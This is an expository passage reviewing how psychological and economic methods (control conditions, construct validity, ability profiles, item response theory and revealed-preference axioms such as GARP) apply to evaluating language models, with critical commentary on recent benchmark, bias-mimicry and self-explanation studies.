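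Ku and colleagues describe an example with vision-language models, which take in images as well as text. Suppose a picture contains a red square and a blue circle among many other colored shapes. A system that examined the shapes one at a time would be unlikely to confuse them. A system that processed them all at once might attach the wrong color to a shape and report a red circle, and it should do this more often when the shapes share more features. The models made errors of this kind, at rates that the overlap of features predicted. They also found a distinctive target easily, but did worse in crowded pictures when only a combination of features distinguished the target. Both results came from the models' behavior alone, and both favor the explanation that the models process all the shapes at once.

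Control conditions address a different rival explanation, that something else changed along with the variable of interest. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027), a review of psychological research on language models, lists many ways this happens. A researcher who compares a model's answers "as a Chinese person" and "as an American" may write one prompt in Chinese and the other in English. The prompts then differ in language, and probably in length, as well as in culture. The obvious control is to test each identity in both languages.

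Some confounds are harder to remove. If a prompt raises the price of a product, the model may infer that the product is better, and the measured effect of price will then include an effect of quality. The researcher can state in the prompt that the quality is unchanged, but Lin warns that spelling out such details can make them artificially prominent.

Psychologists also look for dissociations, where performance on one task doesn't match performance on another that seems related. Some people with amnesia, for example, get better at a skill with practice but don't remember practicing. GPT-4 gave cautious answers when researchers asked it directly whether women are poor at management, but when they asked it to match words to names, it often linked "Julia" with home and wedding and "Ben" with office and salary. A single label such as "unbiased" would therefore predict only one of these behaviors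 correctly.

A dissociation in one direction is fairly weak evidence, since one of the two tasks may be easier. Dissociations in both directions are stronger evidence. If one kind of fine-tuning changed GPT-4's direct answers but not its word associations, and another kind did the reverse, it would be hard to argue that the same thing produced both.

### Does the test measure what its name suggests?

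If a model solves a set of puzzles, we know that it can solve those puzzles. Calling the result "reasoning" requires construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure.

Test scores must first be repeatable. If a test has reliability r, from 0 for pure noise to 1 for perfect repeatability, its correlation with anything else cannot exceed √r. In Lin's example, a reliability of 0.40 caps the correlation at about 0.63, even when the underlying relationship is perfect. Researchers have found models that agree with both "I am an extrovert" and "I am an introvert". Relabeling two options in a moral dilemma from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of the models' choices. Setting the temperature to zero makes the answers to one exact prompt almost perfectly repeatable, but a preference that depends on the labels can still change when the labels do.

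Psychologists then check how the scores relate to other measures. Scores have convergent validity if they correlate with scores on other tests of the same or a related ability, and discriminant validity if they don't correlate with scores on tests of something unrelated. They have predictive validity if they predict something outside the test, such as how well a model will fill in tax forms.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) offers evidence on how often people who build tests for language models do any of this. It reviewed benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks that developers use to compare models. The review started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, mostly from 2018 to 2024. A keyword search narrowed these to 2,189, a language model screened them down to 522, and 29 experts then chose 445 for full review. For each benchmark, the experts recorded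 the phenomenon it was meant to measure, the task, the scoring and the claims its creators made.

Of the 445 papers, 78.2% defined what they were measuring, but almost half of those definitions were contested. About half (53.4%) gave some evidence of construct validity, and 35.2% compared the benchmark with others for similar phenomena, which is the closest most of them came to checking convergent validity. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, and fewer than one in ten used complete real-world tasks.

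These percentages are approximate. When two reviewers coded the same 46 papers, their agreement was moderate, averaging 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Some judgments, such as whether a definition is contested, must have been difficult. It still seems safe to conclude that many benchmarks lack evidence of validity, but differences of a few percentage points may not be meaningful.

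Bean and colleagues also show how a reasonable-looking test can mislead. Examiners choose numbers that are easy to work with for mathematics exams that ban calculators, so a model could do well on such an exam and still fail the same problems with larger numbers.

In *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, Freiesleben (2026) proposes a remedy that the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl described in 1955. Before building a test, researchers should draw up a nomological network, which is a set of stated relations among abilities, and between abilities and test results. For reasoning, Freiesleben starts from an established theory of human abilities. The theory implies that reasoning includes narrower tasks, such as continuing the sequence 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13, and that reasoning scores should rise with working memory scores. Freiesleben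 also expects reasoning scores to be independent of emotional intelligence scores.

Freiesleben cites studies suggesting that some models score extremely high on reasoning and very low on working memory, which doesn't match the human network. Either the tests are poor or the network doesn't apply to language models. Freiesleben would usually suspect the tests first, but accepts that the network may need revising and that revising it would change what "reasoning" means.

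The psychologist Denny Borsboom sets a stricter standard, under which a test is valid only if the ability exists in whatever takes the test and causes the differences in scores. No correlation, however large, can establish this. Freiesleben thinks this standard is too strict for language models, because researchers know so little about what such an ability would be inside one. Freiesleben may well be right if the question is whether the word "reasoning" is useful. But anyone who wants to explain a score by citing the ability needs something like Borsboom's condition. Otherwise the ability is only a name for a group of correlations, and Cummins's complaint about named effects applies.

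Language models also have a problem that human test-takers don't. Larger models tend to do better at almost everything, so two benchmarks can correlate simply because scores on both rise with size. This makes convergent validity easy to show and discriminant validity hard to show. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) builds a statistical model in which size influences abilities, and abilities influence scores, with some measurement error. This statistical model fitted results from a public leaderboard better than the factor models that psychologists use, whose main factor seemed to be a stand-in for size. It also predicted scores on unfamiliar benchmarks better than a rival method based on scaling laws, which are formulas relating performance to size. These results are encouraging, but they don't show that the estimated abilities are what Borsboom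 is looking for.

### Crediting too much and crediting too little

People easily credit a model with a human process because its answers look human. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026) asked 12 models to choose between a standard and a premium version of a product, with a cue that made the purchase sound like either a treat or a practical necessity. Every model chose the premium version more often when the purchase sounded like a treat, as people do, and the average model chose it more than twice as often.

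The theory that Sun and colleagues were testing also explains why people shift. A shopper values an option at

u = α_Q × quality − α_P × price,

where the two α's are the weights that the shopper gives to quality and price. Thinking of jam as a treat makes quality count for more and price for less. To check this in the models, the researchers varied price and quality separately and measured how strongly the models responded. They could do so for ten of the twelve. In only 26% of the combinations of model and cue did both responses move as the theory predicts. If each had moved up or down at random, the figure would have been 25%.

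A researcher who had looked only at the choices would have concluded that the models shop as people do. (The conclusion that they don't depends on the theory being right about people.)

The opposite mistake is to conclude that a model lacks an ability because it failed a test suited to humans. Ku and colleagues cite an experiment on gambles in which models chose noisily, and sometimes ignored the probabilities, when they had to answer at once. When they wrote out their reasoning first, their choices were almost completely rational. A researcher who ran only the first version could have reported that the models can't weigh probabilities. Lin mentions failures caused by a limit on answer length. Bean and colleagues found that 21.1% of benchmarks require a special output format. Following the format can be a test in itself, so they recommend measuring that skill separately and allowing retries.

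Different checks guard against these mistakes. If a success looks suspicious, the researcher should change the task's surface details but keep the underlying problem the same, so that a memorized pattern no longer helps. If a failure looks suspicious, the researcher should remove demands unrelated to the ability. In many studies, researchers run only one of these checks, and it tends to be the one that tests the conclusion they least expected.

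### Do models copy what people choose?

Language models show many of the biases that psychologists have found in human decisions, perhaps simply because they copy human preferences from their training text. In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) designed an experiment to find out what kind of copying this might be.

They invented two currencies, Tenits and Tanas, and told the models that one is worth exactly as much as the other. In the first study they added that people prefer 11 Tenits to 12 Tanas, 26 Tenits to 28 Tanas, and so on. These people give up money to have Tenits, so they must like them better. In the second study they told the models that people prefer 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas, 28 Tenits to 26 Tanas, and so on. Here people may just be taking the larger amount. They could even make the closest choice, 413 Tenits over 407 Tanas, while valuing a Tana almost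 1.5% more than a Tenit. Half of the sessions in each study swapped the two currencies.

The models then chose for themselves between a lottery that paid either 10 Tenits or 10 Tanas, with equal chances, and a sure amount of 10, 8 or 5 in one currency. The currencies are equal in value, so the lottery is always worth 10. The question is whether a model takes the sure amount more readily when it is in the currency that people chose.

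| Hypothesis about the model | First study: people give up money for the currency | Second study: people take the larger amount |
|---|---|---|
| It considers only value | No favorite | No favorite |
| It works out correctly what people like, and adopts that | Favors their currency | No favorite |
| It follows whichever currency people reportedly chose | Favors their currency | Favors their currency |

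Each study had 400 separate sessions at a temperature of 0.7, half with GPT-4o and half with Qwen 2.5. The models favored the reported currency in both studies. The effect was 0.61 standard deviations in the first study and 0.72 in the second, according to the main results. A later sentence in the paper gives 0.82 for the first study, which would make the effect slightly weaker in the second, where the choices were uninformative. Yechiam and Tarabeih describe the two effects as similar in size.

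This result counts against the first two hypotheses, but value still mattered. In the first study, 37.5% of sessions followed the human preference when doing so cost nothing, and 17.0% did when it cost half the expected winnings.

A weakness of the second study is that its prompt also said people "tend to treat them differently" and used the word "prefer", so a careful human reader might have concluded that people do like Tenits better. Yechiam and Tarabeih didn't give the task to people, which would have been a useful control. Repeating the study without those words would also help. The 100 sessions in each condition also aren't equivalent to 100 people. Lin warns that treating repeated answers from one model as independent participants makes results look more certain than they are.

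Two more studies looked at loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains. Yechiam and Tarabeih offered the models coin tosses that would either win $6 or lose an amount between $2 and $7. They estimated λ, the weight of a loss relative to a gain, from the losses a model accepted. A λ of 1 means equal weight. If a model accepted a loss of $4 but not $5, for example, λ was the average of 6/4 and 6/5, or 1.35.

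Qwen's loss-aversion parameter, λ, was about 0.93 when the prompt described an experiment whose participants were the opposite of loss-averse, and 1.74 when they were loss-averse. GPT-4o's λ changed less, from about 1.07 to 1.24. Whether the experiment had 10,583 participants or 43 made almost no difference, which would be surprising if the models were weighing evidence about people.

The last study gave the models real scientific abstracts that treat loss aversion as a bias. GPT-4o's λ was 1.09 with no abstract, 1.79 after an abstract that reported strong loss aversion, and 1.04 after one that reported hardly any. Yechiam and Tarabeih suggest that papers about biases could become self-fulfilling. But the prompt told the models to answer using only the information provided, so they may have been following that instruction.

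All of these experiments changed the prompt but not the training. They show that two models from 2024 copy reported choices when the prompt includes the report. The paper's subtitle refers to "the origins" of decision bias, but to identify those, one would want to train otherwise identical models on text with and without such reports.

### When the model explains itself

In the second currency study, GPT-4o wrote in every answer that people preferred the currency they had chosen. Psychologists have learned to be careful about treating such statements as the reason for a behavior.

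In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who compared four identical pairs of stockings. They strongly favored the pair on the far right, but when asked why, none of them mentioned its position. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their own behavior with the same plausible theories an onlooker would use. K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon replied in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980) that the reliability of a report depends on how it is produced. People who think aloud during a task can give good evidence about what they are attending to, but people who give reasons afterwards may have to make them up.

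A chain of thought is a bit like thinking aloud, and an explanation that follows the answer is like giving reasons afterwards. Researchers can treat either text as data and test what they can predict from it. The usual test is to show people a model's answer to one question, with or without the explanation, and compare how well they predict its answer to an altered question.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, did this with 18 models and 7,000 altered cases, such as a description of a patient with one or two details changed. The predictors were five other language models. Mayne and colleagues measured how much of the possible improvement the explanations delivered:

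gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, for example, the gain is a third of the possible improvement. Every model's explanations helped, with gains of 11% to 37% on this measure, or 4 to 11 percentage points of accuracy.

Mayne and colleagues also ran a comparison like Nisbett and Wilson's comparison with an onlooker. They took explanations from other models that had given the same answer, and these helped less in predicting the model's answers to altered questions than its own explanations did, even when the other models were stronger. They infer that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. That may be right, but a simpler possibility is that the same tendencies could shape both the explanation and the answer to the altered question, because the same network produces both. This could happen even if the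 explanation isn't a report of anything.

Between 5% and 15% of explanations misled all five predictors. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and swerving into four women. It let the car continue, on the principle of not intervening. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved into the men.

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, tested three small models on questions about short passages, again with a language model as the predictor. Explanations given after the answer raised the predictor's accuracy by only 3 to 4 points. Chains of thought raised it by 18 to 24, as Ericsson and Simon might have expected. But a chain of thought also contains information about the passage. When the predictor used one model's chain of thought to predict a different model's answers, much of the gain remained. Llama 3's chains of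 thought raised accuracy by 24 points on its own answers and by an average of 18 on the other models' answers. So perhaps three quarters of the gain came from help with the question and had little to do with Llama 3.

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) tested whether GPT-4's explanations helped 28 volunteers predict its answers to altered yes-or-no questions. With explanations, their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, and their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a scale from 1 to 5. Some volunteers abandoned a correct prediction because a detail in the explanation sounded persuasive. The explanations helped most when they stated a criterion that volunteers could apply directly to the new question.

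Language models that made the same kind of prediction gained far more, about 15 points for a stronger model and 30 for a weaker one. Chains of thought did no better than explanations given afterwards. On the questions that people also answered, a model's predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The larger gains in studies that use models as predictors may therefore be weak evidence of what a human reader would learn.

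## Can a profile of abilities explain success and failure on new tasks?

Hong and Roth's volunteers predicted GPT-4's answers only slightly better with its explanations than without them. Another approach is to measure what a model can do instead of relying on what it writes about itself. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues do this in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (*Nature*, 2026; preprint 2025). They score every question for how much of each ability it demands, score a model on the same abilities, and compare the two.

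*Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, 2026) explains the idea with a high jumper. We can predict whether she'll clear the next bar if we know that she can clear two metres, but not if we only know that she succeeded in 85% of her attempts, because that percentage depends on how high the bars were.

### From a question to its demands

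Zhou and colleagues wrote 18 rubrics, or scoring guides. Eleven cover cognitive abilities, such as logical reasoning or working out what other people think, and five cover kinds of knowledge. The other two, atypicality and volume, cover things that make a question harder without requiring more ability. Atypicality is low if a model has probably seen something similar in training. Volume is how long a competent person would need to answer. Ten simple additions are harder to get entirely right than one, although the arithmetic is no more advanced. A separate measure, unguessability, is the chance that a guess is wrong, so it is 75% for a question with four options.

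Each rubric runs from level 0, where the question doesn't need the ability, to level 5 and above. As a rule of thumb, a question is at level *l* if at least 95% of random groups of 10^*l* people would include someone who could answer it. That means groups of ten at level 1 and 100,000 at level 5. On the knowledge scales, the five levels correspond roughly to elementary school, middle school, high school, undergraduate study and graduate study.

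The levels are a matter of judgment, because nobody gave the questions to 100,000 people. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) takes a step toward checking them, using questions for which researchers know how many people answered correctly. Those people weren't a random sample of humanity, and the researchers use a language model to help adjust for this, so some judgment remains.

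Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o assign the levels, giving it one rubric and one question at a time. This produced 289,944 scores for 16,108 questions. As a check, five of the authors scored a sample of 900 and discussed their larger disagreements. GPT-4o's agreement with their consensus averaged 0.86 on an index where 0.7 usually counts as good. Some individual scores were still far apart. For the question "What are the results of fertilization?", the human scorers gave a 0 for knowledge of applied science and GPT-4o gave a 4.

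### From results to an ability score

Zhou and colleagues measure how much Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, knows about natural science using the 3,785 questions on which no other demand is higher than the demand for natural science. They calculate the share of correct answers at each level of that demand and fit a falling S-shaped curve, called a characteristic curve, to these shares. The model's ability score is the level at which the curve passes 50%. This level is 4.3, so the model should get about half of the questions right there and more at lower levels. The model's 18 ability scores together make up its ability profile.

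The model answered 62% of the selected questions correctly. If someone added 500 copies of every level-5 question, that percentage would fall below 40%, but the curve and the score of 4.3 would stay the same. This stability is an advantage over a percentage, though a different set of questions might still give a different score. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that, because of how they select questions, the curve depends on which demands happen to occur together in the set. The fit also assumes that success falls to zero at an imaginary level 20, and it gives this assumption half of the total weight. Some models have scores well above 5, where there were hardly any questions to test them on, so I would not rely much on those scores.

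The curve comes from item response theory, which psychologists use to analyze exams. A common version gives the probability of a correct answer as

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

where θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates stronger test-takers from weaker ones. When ability equals difficulty, the probability is 50%. The simplest version sets a to 1, and another adds a minimum chance of success for lucky guesses.

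In item response theory, researchers usually estimate ability and difficulty together from a table of which questions each test-taker got right. A question is rated as difficult if many test-takers got it wrong, so the estimates can change when different test-takers are added. This is a problem for language models because new ones appear often. A question that nobody has answered also has no difficulty score, except in a few extensions of the theory. Zhou and colleagues avoid both problems by using the rubrics to measure difficulty and estimating a model's ability from that model's own results.

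### From scores to a prediction

Zhou and colleagues illustrate the last step with an imaginary model whose four abilities are (1, 2, 4, 2) and a question whose demands are (0, 4, 1, 0). They predict that the model will fail, because its second ability is too low. The supplement to the *Nature* paper includes a simple formula for turning such comparisons into probabilities, which is the formula above with a set to 1:

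| Ability | Model's score | Question's demand | Difference | Chance of success on this demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0 | 1 | 73% |
| Second | 2 | 4 | −2 | 12% |
| Third | 4 | 1 | 3 | 95% |
| Fourth | 2 | 0 | 2 | 88% |

The formula is rough, since it gives only a 73% chance on an ability that the question doesn't need. The larger problem is how to combine the four chances. If the model has to meet every demand, and the chances are independent, we multiply them and get 7%, so the model will almost certainly fail. But Zhou and colleagues suggest a kind of average. With the geometric mean (here, the fourth root of the product), the result is 52%, and the predicted failure becomes a coin toss. (Their full rule also has a term for guessing, which the example doesn't specify.)

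The example therefore depends on a strong ability not making up for a weak one. But sometimes it can, as when we might recognize a friend by voice when it is too dark to see their face. We can't tell from a profile of abilities whether one ability can make up for another in a given case.

Zhou and colleagues make their main predictions with a separate program for each language model, called an assessor, which doesn't use the ability scores. They train it to predict from a question's demands whether the model will answer correctly. The assessor is a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. It can learn, for example, that a model tends to fail when two demands are both high, even if it usually succeeds when only one is. Learning such combinations makes the assessor a better predictor than the simple formula, but it also means its success isn't direct evidence for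 the profile.

### How well do the predictions hold up?

The study covered 15 models from OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek. The 16,108 questions came from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, including law school admission tests, chemistry problems and olympiad mathematics. The weakest model answered 10% correctly and the strongest, OpenAI's o1, answered 84%.

Zhou and colleagues judged the assessors by two measures. The first, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), shows how well an assessor ranks questions by the model's chance of success. It is the probability that the assessor gave a higher chance of success to a randomly chosen question that the model got right than to a randomly chosen one that it got wrong, with ties counting as half. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

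The second measure, calibration error, is about whether the predicted percentages are correct. If an assessor gives a 70% chance to a group of questions and the model gets 64% of them right, the gap for that group is 0.06. Zhou and colleagues sort the predictions into ten groups, from lowest to highest, and average the gaps:

calibration error = Σ (nₖ / N) × |predictedₖ − actualₖ|,

where nₖ is the number of questions in group k and N is the total. We need both measures, because someone who always predicts a model's average accuracy can be perfectly calibrated on familiar tasks and still have no idea which questions it will get wrong.

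The preprint reports three tests of the assessor. The first used new questions from tasks the assessor had trained on. The second used tasks withheld from training, and the third used whole benchmarks withheld from training. The preprint compares the assessor with two others that worked from the wording of the questions. One averaged numerical codes for the words, and the other was a small, fine-tuned Llama model. The averages below give more weight to the more accurate models, with AUROC first and calibration error second.

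| Assessor | Familiar tasks | Withheld tasks | Withheld benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand scores | 0.839 / 0.011 | 0.810 / 0.022 | 0.747 / 0.037 |
| Word codes | 0.805 / 0.032 | 0.740 / 0.047 | 0.480 / 0.114 |
| Fine-tuned Llama | 0.840 / 0.043 | 0.788 / 0.075 | 0.692 / 0.121 |

The *Nature* version has almost the same AUROCs for the demand scores, at 0.838, 0.811 and 0.747. On familiar tasks, the fine-tuned Llama ranks questions as well as the demand scores do, but its calibration error is about four times as large. The demand scores have a larger advantage on withheld benchmarks, where the word codes do slightly worse than chance. The rubrics seem to capture something that carries over between benchmarks, and much of what the other assessors learned seems not to.

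Even so, the predictions get noticeably worse. AUROC falls only from 0.882 to 0.826 for GPT-4o, but from 0.853 to 0.710 for o1. Zhou and colleagues attribute the drop to gaps in the data, which has too few combinations of demands and too few very hard questions. They expect better coverage to improve the predictions, which is plausible but not yet shown.

Microsoft's post about the research, *ADeLe*, gives a more impressive figure: about 88% accuracy in predicting how GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B perform on new tasks. This appears to be the AUROC on familiar tasks, which was 0.882 for GPT-4o and 0.870 for Llama. AUROC doesn't measure the percentage of predictions that are correct.

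A simpler comparison in the supplement raises a more serious doubt about the idea of a profile. Zhou and colleagues asked GPT-4o to rate each question's difficulty from 1 to 5, with no rubric, and trained an assessor on that rating alone. Its AUROC was 0.73 on familiar tasks and about 0.70 in both of the harder tests. The assessor trained on the detailed demand scores did better by about 0.11 on familiar tasks but only about 0.05 on withheld benchmarks. Most of its ability to predict success on a new benchmark may therefore come from a general estimate of how hard each question is. An assessor that used only atypicality, volume and unguessability, which are not cognitive abilities, reached 0.74 on familiar tasks but dropped to 0.64 on withheld benchmarks.

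The simple formula, which does use the ability scores, reached 0.76 at best across all the questions. That is respectable for a rule with so little fitting, but well below the assessor's 0.84.

None of the 15 models is more recent than early 2025, and newer models would probably need harder questions. Zhou and colleagues propose a second set of rubrics for levels 5 to 10. Other researchers have since taken up the method. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) draws on it to measure propensities, or what a model tends to do, alongside what it can do. Prunty and colleagues profiled six AI systems on a different list of 18 abilities and asked 410 employees which abilities mattered most in their work. The employees rated how important each ability was, not what level of it their work required, so an employer could use the results to choose where to try out a system but not to determine whether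 it would be capable enough.

### Does a low ability explain a failure?

Suppose the imaginary model does fail. Zhou and colleagues would attribute the failure to its low second ability. But they inferred that ability from the model's earlier successes and failures, so even with a number attached, this explanation may be as empty as saying that a sleeping pill works because it has a dormitive virtue.

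The explanation isn't entirely circular, because the demands don't come from the tested model's results. GPT-4o can score a question's demands before the tested model has seen it. The model could then turn out to do just as well at level 4 as at level 1, which would make the scale useless for explaining its results. On most of the scales, success did fall as demand rose. Item response theory is more open to the charge of circularity because it infers difficulty, as well as ability, from the results.

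The explanation also identifies the second demand as the cause of the failure and rules out the other three, which is more specific than "the question was too hard". It could be wrong about which demand was responsible. It also doesn't explain why the ability is 2 and not 4, or what having the ability consists of. An athlete's two-metre limit explains why she failed to clear three metres, but a coach would also want to know about her run-up. In Cummins's terms, the ability itself still needs explaining.

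A second worry about circularity is that GPT-4o is both the scorer and one of the models tested, so it might give a high score to whatever it finds confusing. Prunty and colleagues reply that applying a rubric differs from answering the question, and that the rubrics contain human judgments. Zhou and colleagues also repeated the work with DeepSeek-V3 as the scorer and got nearly the same AUROCs (0.835, 0.809 and 0.739).

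These replies help, but different language models may have trouble with the same questions. The scale that contributed most to the predictions measures how much a question requires someone to know what they do and don't know. The score a model gives a question on that scale could partly reflect the model's own uncertainty about the answer. Scores from people would settle this better, but only 900 questions have them so far.

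### What would make the explanation causal?

The preprint states that the method allows for "causal" explanation and lets us explore what would happen if an ability were higher or a demand lower. This kind of claim fits an interventionist account of explanation. But the study mostly compared existing questions, which differ in many ways at once. For example, the scale for forming concepts and abstractions correlates above 0.8 with two other scales, so it is hard to tell which of the three makes the difference.

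One of the paper's examples has this problem. A 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model solved 61.8% of the easy problems and 13.3% of the hard ones in a set of olympiad mathematics problems. Zhou and colleagues attribute the drop to reasoning demands, which rose from mostly level 3 toward level 4, close to the limit of the model's ability. They may be right, but the hard problems were also a little less familiar, took longer to solve, and required more monitoring of one's own thinking.

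A researcher could test the claim by changing one demand and keeping the rest the same. For example, a chemistry problem might require the boiling point of a liquid and then a calculation. Giving the boiling point in the question lowers the demand for knowledge without changing the calculation. If the model now succeeds, and adding an irrelevant fact of the same length instead doesn't help, missing knowledge was probably the reason it failed. In the imaginary case, lowering the second demand from 4 to 1 should usually turn failure into success, while lowering the third from 1 to 0 should make almost no difference. If both changes helped equally, the profile's explanation of the failure would name the wrong cause, even if its prediction was correct.

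Changing a model's ability is harder. OpenAI's o1 and the DeepSeek models, which write out long chains of thought, scored higher on logical reasoning than many other models, but their training also differed. A cleaner test would compare one model with and without written steps and check whether the profile predicts which questions it gets right only with them.

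## When does a pattern of choices count as a preference?

An investor might learn from an ability profile that a model can draw up both a cautious portfolio and a risky one, but not which one it will recommend if the instructions leave the choice open. People tend to explain such a recommendation by a preference, as in "It chose bonds because it prefers safety." If the only evidence for the preference is that the model chose bonds, this explanation just restates the choice, as saying that opium has a "dormitive virtue" just restates that it puts people to sleep.

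Since the 1930s, economists have asked the same question about people's choices. They worked out exactly when a set of choices fits a stable ranking of the options, but they still disagree about whether such a ranking explains the choices or only summarizes them.

### From Samuelson to Afriat

Economists used to explain purchases by utility, an inner satisfaction that nobody knew how to measure. In 1938, Paul Samuelson tried to replace it with a condition on purchases alone. If you buy one bundle of goods when you could have afforded another, you shouldn't buy the second at another time when you could have afforded the first. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) traces what followed. In 1950, Hendrik Houthakker extended the condition to chains, so that someone who picks A over B and B over C shouldn't then pick C over A. In 1967, Sydney Afriat proved which finite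 lists of choices a utility function can fit. A utility function here is only a rule that gives each option a number, so that the chooser always takes the affordable option with the highest number. In 1982, Hal Varian set out practical ways to test whether a list of choices fits such a function.

The condition that economists now test is the generalized axiom of revealed preference, or GARP. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, states it as part of a proposal to evaluate and train language models by their consistency. Suppose that on occasion t the prices are pₜ and the chooser takes the bundle xₜ, which costs pₜ · xₜ. If another bundle xₛ would have cost no more, so that pₜ · xₛ ≤ pₜ · xₜ, then xₜ is "directly revealed preferred" to xₛ. If a chain of such comparisons leads from xₜ to xₛ, then xₜ is "revealed preferred" to xₛ. GARP requires that whenever this is so,

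pₛ · xₜ ≥ pₛ · xₛ.

In words, xₜ must not have been the cheaper of the two on the day when the chooser took xₛ.

A shopper buys apples and pears. On Monday apples cost $1 and pears $2, and on Tuesday the prices are reversed.

| Day | Prices (apple, pear) | Bundle taken (apples, pears) | Its cost | Cost of the other day's bundle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | (1, 2) | (2, 4) | $10 | $8 |
| Tuesday | (2, 1) | (4, 2) | $10 | $8 |

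On both days, the buyer takes more of whichever fruit is more expensive that day and passes up the other day's bundle, which would have cost less. The choices violate the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP) because each reveals a preference for that day's bundle over the other.

According to Afriat's theorem, a set of choices satisfies GARP if and only if some utility function fits all of them. The theorem also guarantees that if any reasonable function fits, then so does one that is continuous, rises with the amount of each good and is concave (roughly, mixtures are at least as good as extremes). To test for this, we look for a number uₜ for each bundle and a positive number λₜ for each occasion, such that for every pair

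uₛ − uₜ ≤ λₜ × (pₜ · xₛ − pₜ · xₜ).

For the fruit example, with Monday as 1 and Tuesday as 2, this gives u₂ − u₁ ≤ −2λ₁ and u₁ − u₂ ≤ −2λ₂. The first requires Tuesday's bundle to have lower utility than Monday's and the second requires the reverse, so no numbers satisfy both inequalities.

### How far from consistent, and how hard is the test?

GARP either holds or fails, so a buyer who wastes a cent fails just as a buyer who wastes half the budget does. Afriat therefore proposed a measure of degree, the critical cost efficiency index, or CCEI. It ignores a comparison unless the rejected bundle would have cost at most a fraction e of what the chooser spent:

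pₜ · xₛ ≤ e × pₜ · xₜ.

The index is the upper limit of the values of e for which the remaining comparisons contain no conflict, so a perfectly consistent chooser scores 1. For the fruit buyer, each comparison counts only if 8 ≤ 10e, or e ≥ 0.8. Below 0.8, both comparisons drop out and the conflict disappears, so the buyer's index is 0.8.

The index can be 1 even though GARP fails, if a rejected bundle costs exactly as much as the chosen one. Andrews proves that drawing prices at random from a continuous range avoids such ties. Another measure is how much money a trader could extract from the chooser. For example, a trader who knew our buyer's habits could buy four apples and two pears for $8 on Monday, then sell them to the buyer for $10 on Tuesday. But this kind of measure can jump when the choices change only slightly.

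A high consistency score also means little if almost anyone would get one. The power of a consistency test is its chance of catching a chooser who isn't following any stable ranking. Suppose someone spends $10 each day on a completely random mix of apples and pears, with fractions of a fruit allowed. Monday's and Tuesday's choices conflict only if each would have been cheaper on the other day. If a third of the possible mixes on each day meet that condition, the chance of a conflict is 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9, so the random shopper passes about 89% of the time. More goods and more sets of prices, especially ones whose budgets overlap a lot, give an inconsistent chooser more opportunities to fail.

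### Does a fitted utility explain the choices?

The economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer argue in *The Case for Mindless Economics* (2011) that economics needs only choices. As Dietrich and List summarize this view in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics* (2016), economists should test theories only against choices, and two theories that imply the same choices are the same theory. Saying that someone maximizes a utility function is then a compact way to describe what they choose. Philosophers call this behaviorism about preferences.

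The best argument for Gul and Pesendorfer's position is that a brain scan can't refute a theory of demand that makes claims only about what people buy, just as a study of cats can't refute a theorem about prime numbers. The comparison with cats comes from a comment at Econlib (2006), whose writer accepts the principle but thinks Gul and Pesendorfer push it too far. Their position suits some purposes. For example, a bank that only wants to know which portfolios a model will pick can use an accurate summary of the model's choices without needing to know what causes them.

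Dietrich and List defend mentalism, the view that preferences are real mental states. They accuse Gul and Pesendorfer of confusing the evidence for a theory with its content. Archaeologists dig up pots, but their theories are about the people who used them. Similarly, an economist could use only choices as evidence and still hold that preferences exist and cause those choices. Dietrich and List add that scientists normally accept the existence of whatever their best theories require, such as electrons, unless they have a separate reason to doubt the theory. The best economic theories of decisions require preferences and beliefs, so they argue that we should provisionally accept those too.

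This argument is weaker for language models than for people. It assumes that a theory of preferences is the best available explanation of the behavior, and nobody has shown that for language models. The wording of prompts and the content of training text might explain the behavior better.

Dietrich and List's other argument carries over more easily. They borrow an example from the economist Amartya Sen, in which a dinner guest offered a large, a medium and a small apple takes the medium one, but takes the small one when the large one is gone. No ranking of apples by size fits both choices, but the guest is only being polite. The guest may be following a rule of manners or may want the host's approval. Both explanations fit the choices made at the table, but they lead us to expect different behavior if the host leaves the room. So two different explanations can fit every choice observed so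 far. Schipper (2009), in *How mindless is standard economics really?*, goes further, arguing that even standard economic theory has content that no choice procedure could reveal.

### Newer defenses of revealed preference

Philosophers usually raise two objections to behaviorism about preferences. The first is that we can't infer a preference from a choice without knowing what the chooser believes. Someone who swallows a spoonful of wasabi may have thought it was avocado. The fruit buyer might think that expensive fruit is fresher. Monday's pears and Tuesday's pears would then be different goods to the buyer, and the choices wouldn't conflict. Lin makes the same point about language models when warning about prices and perceived quality.

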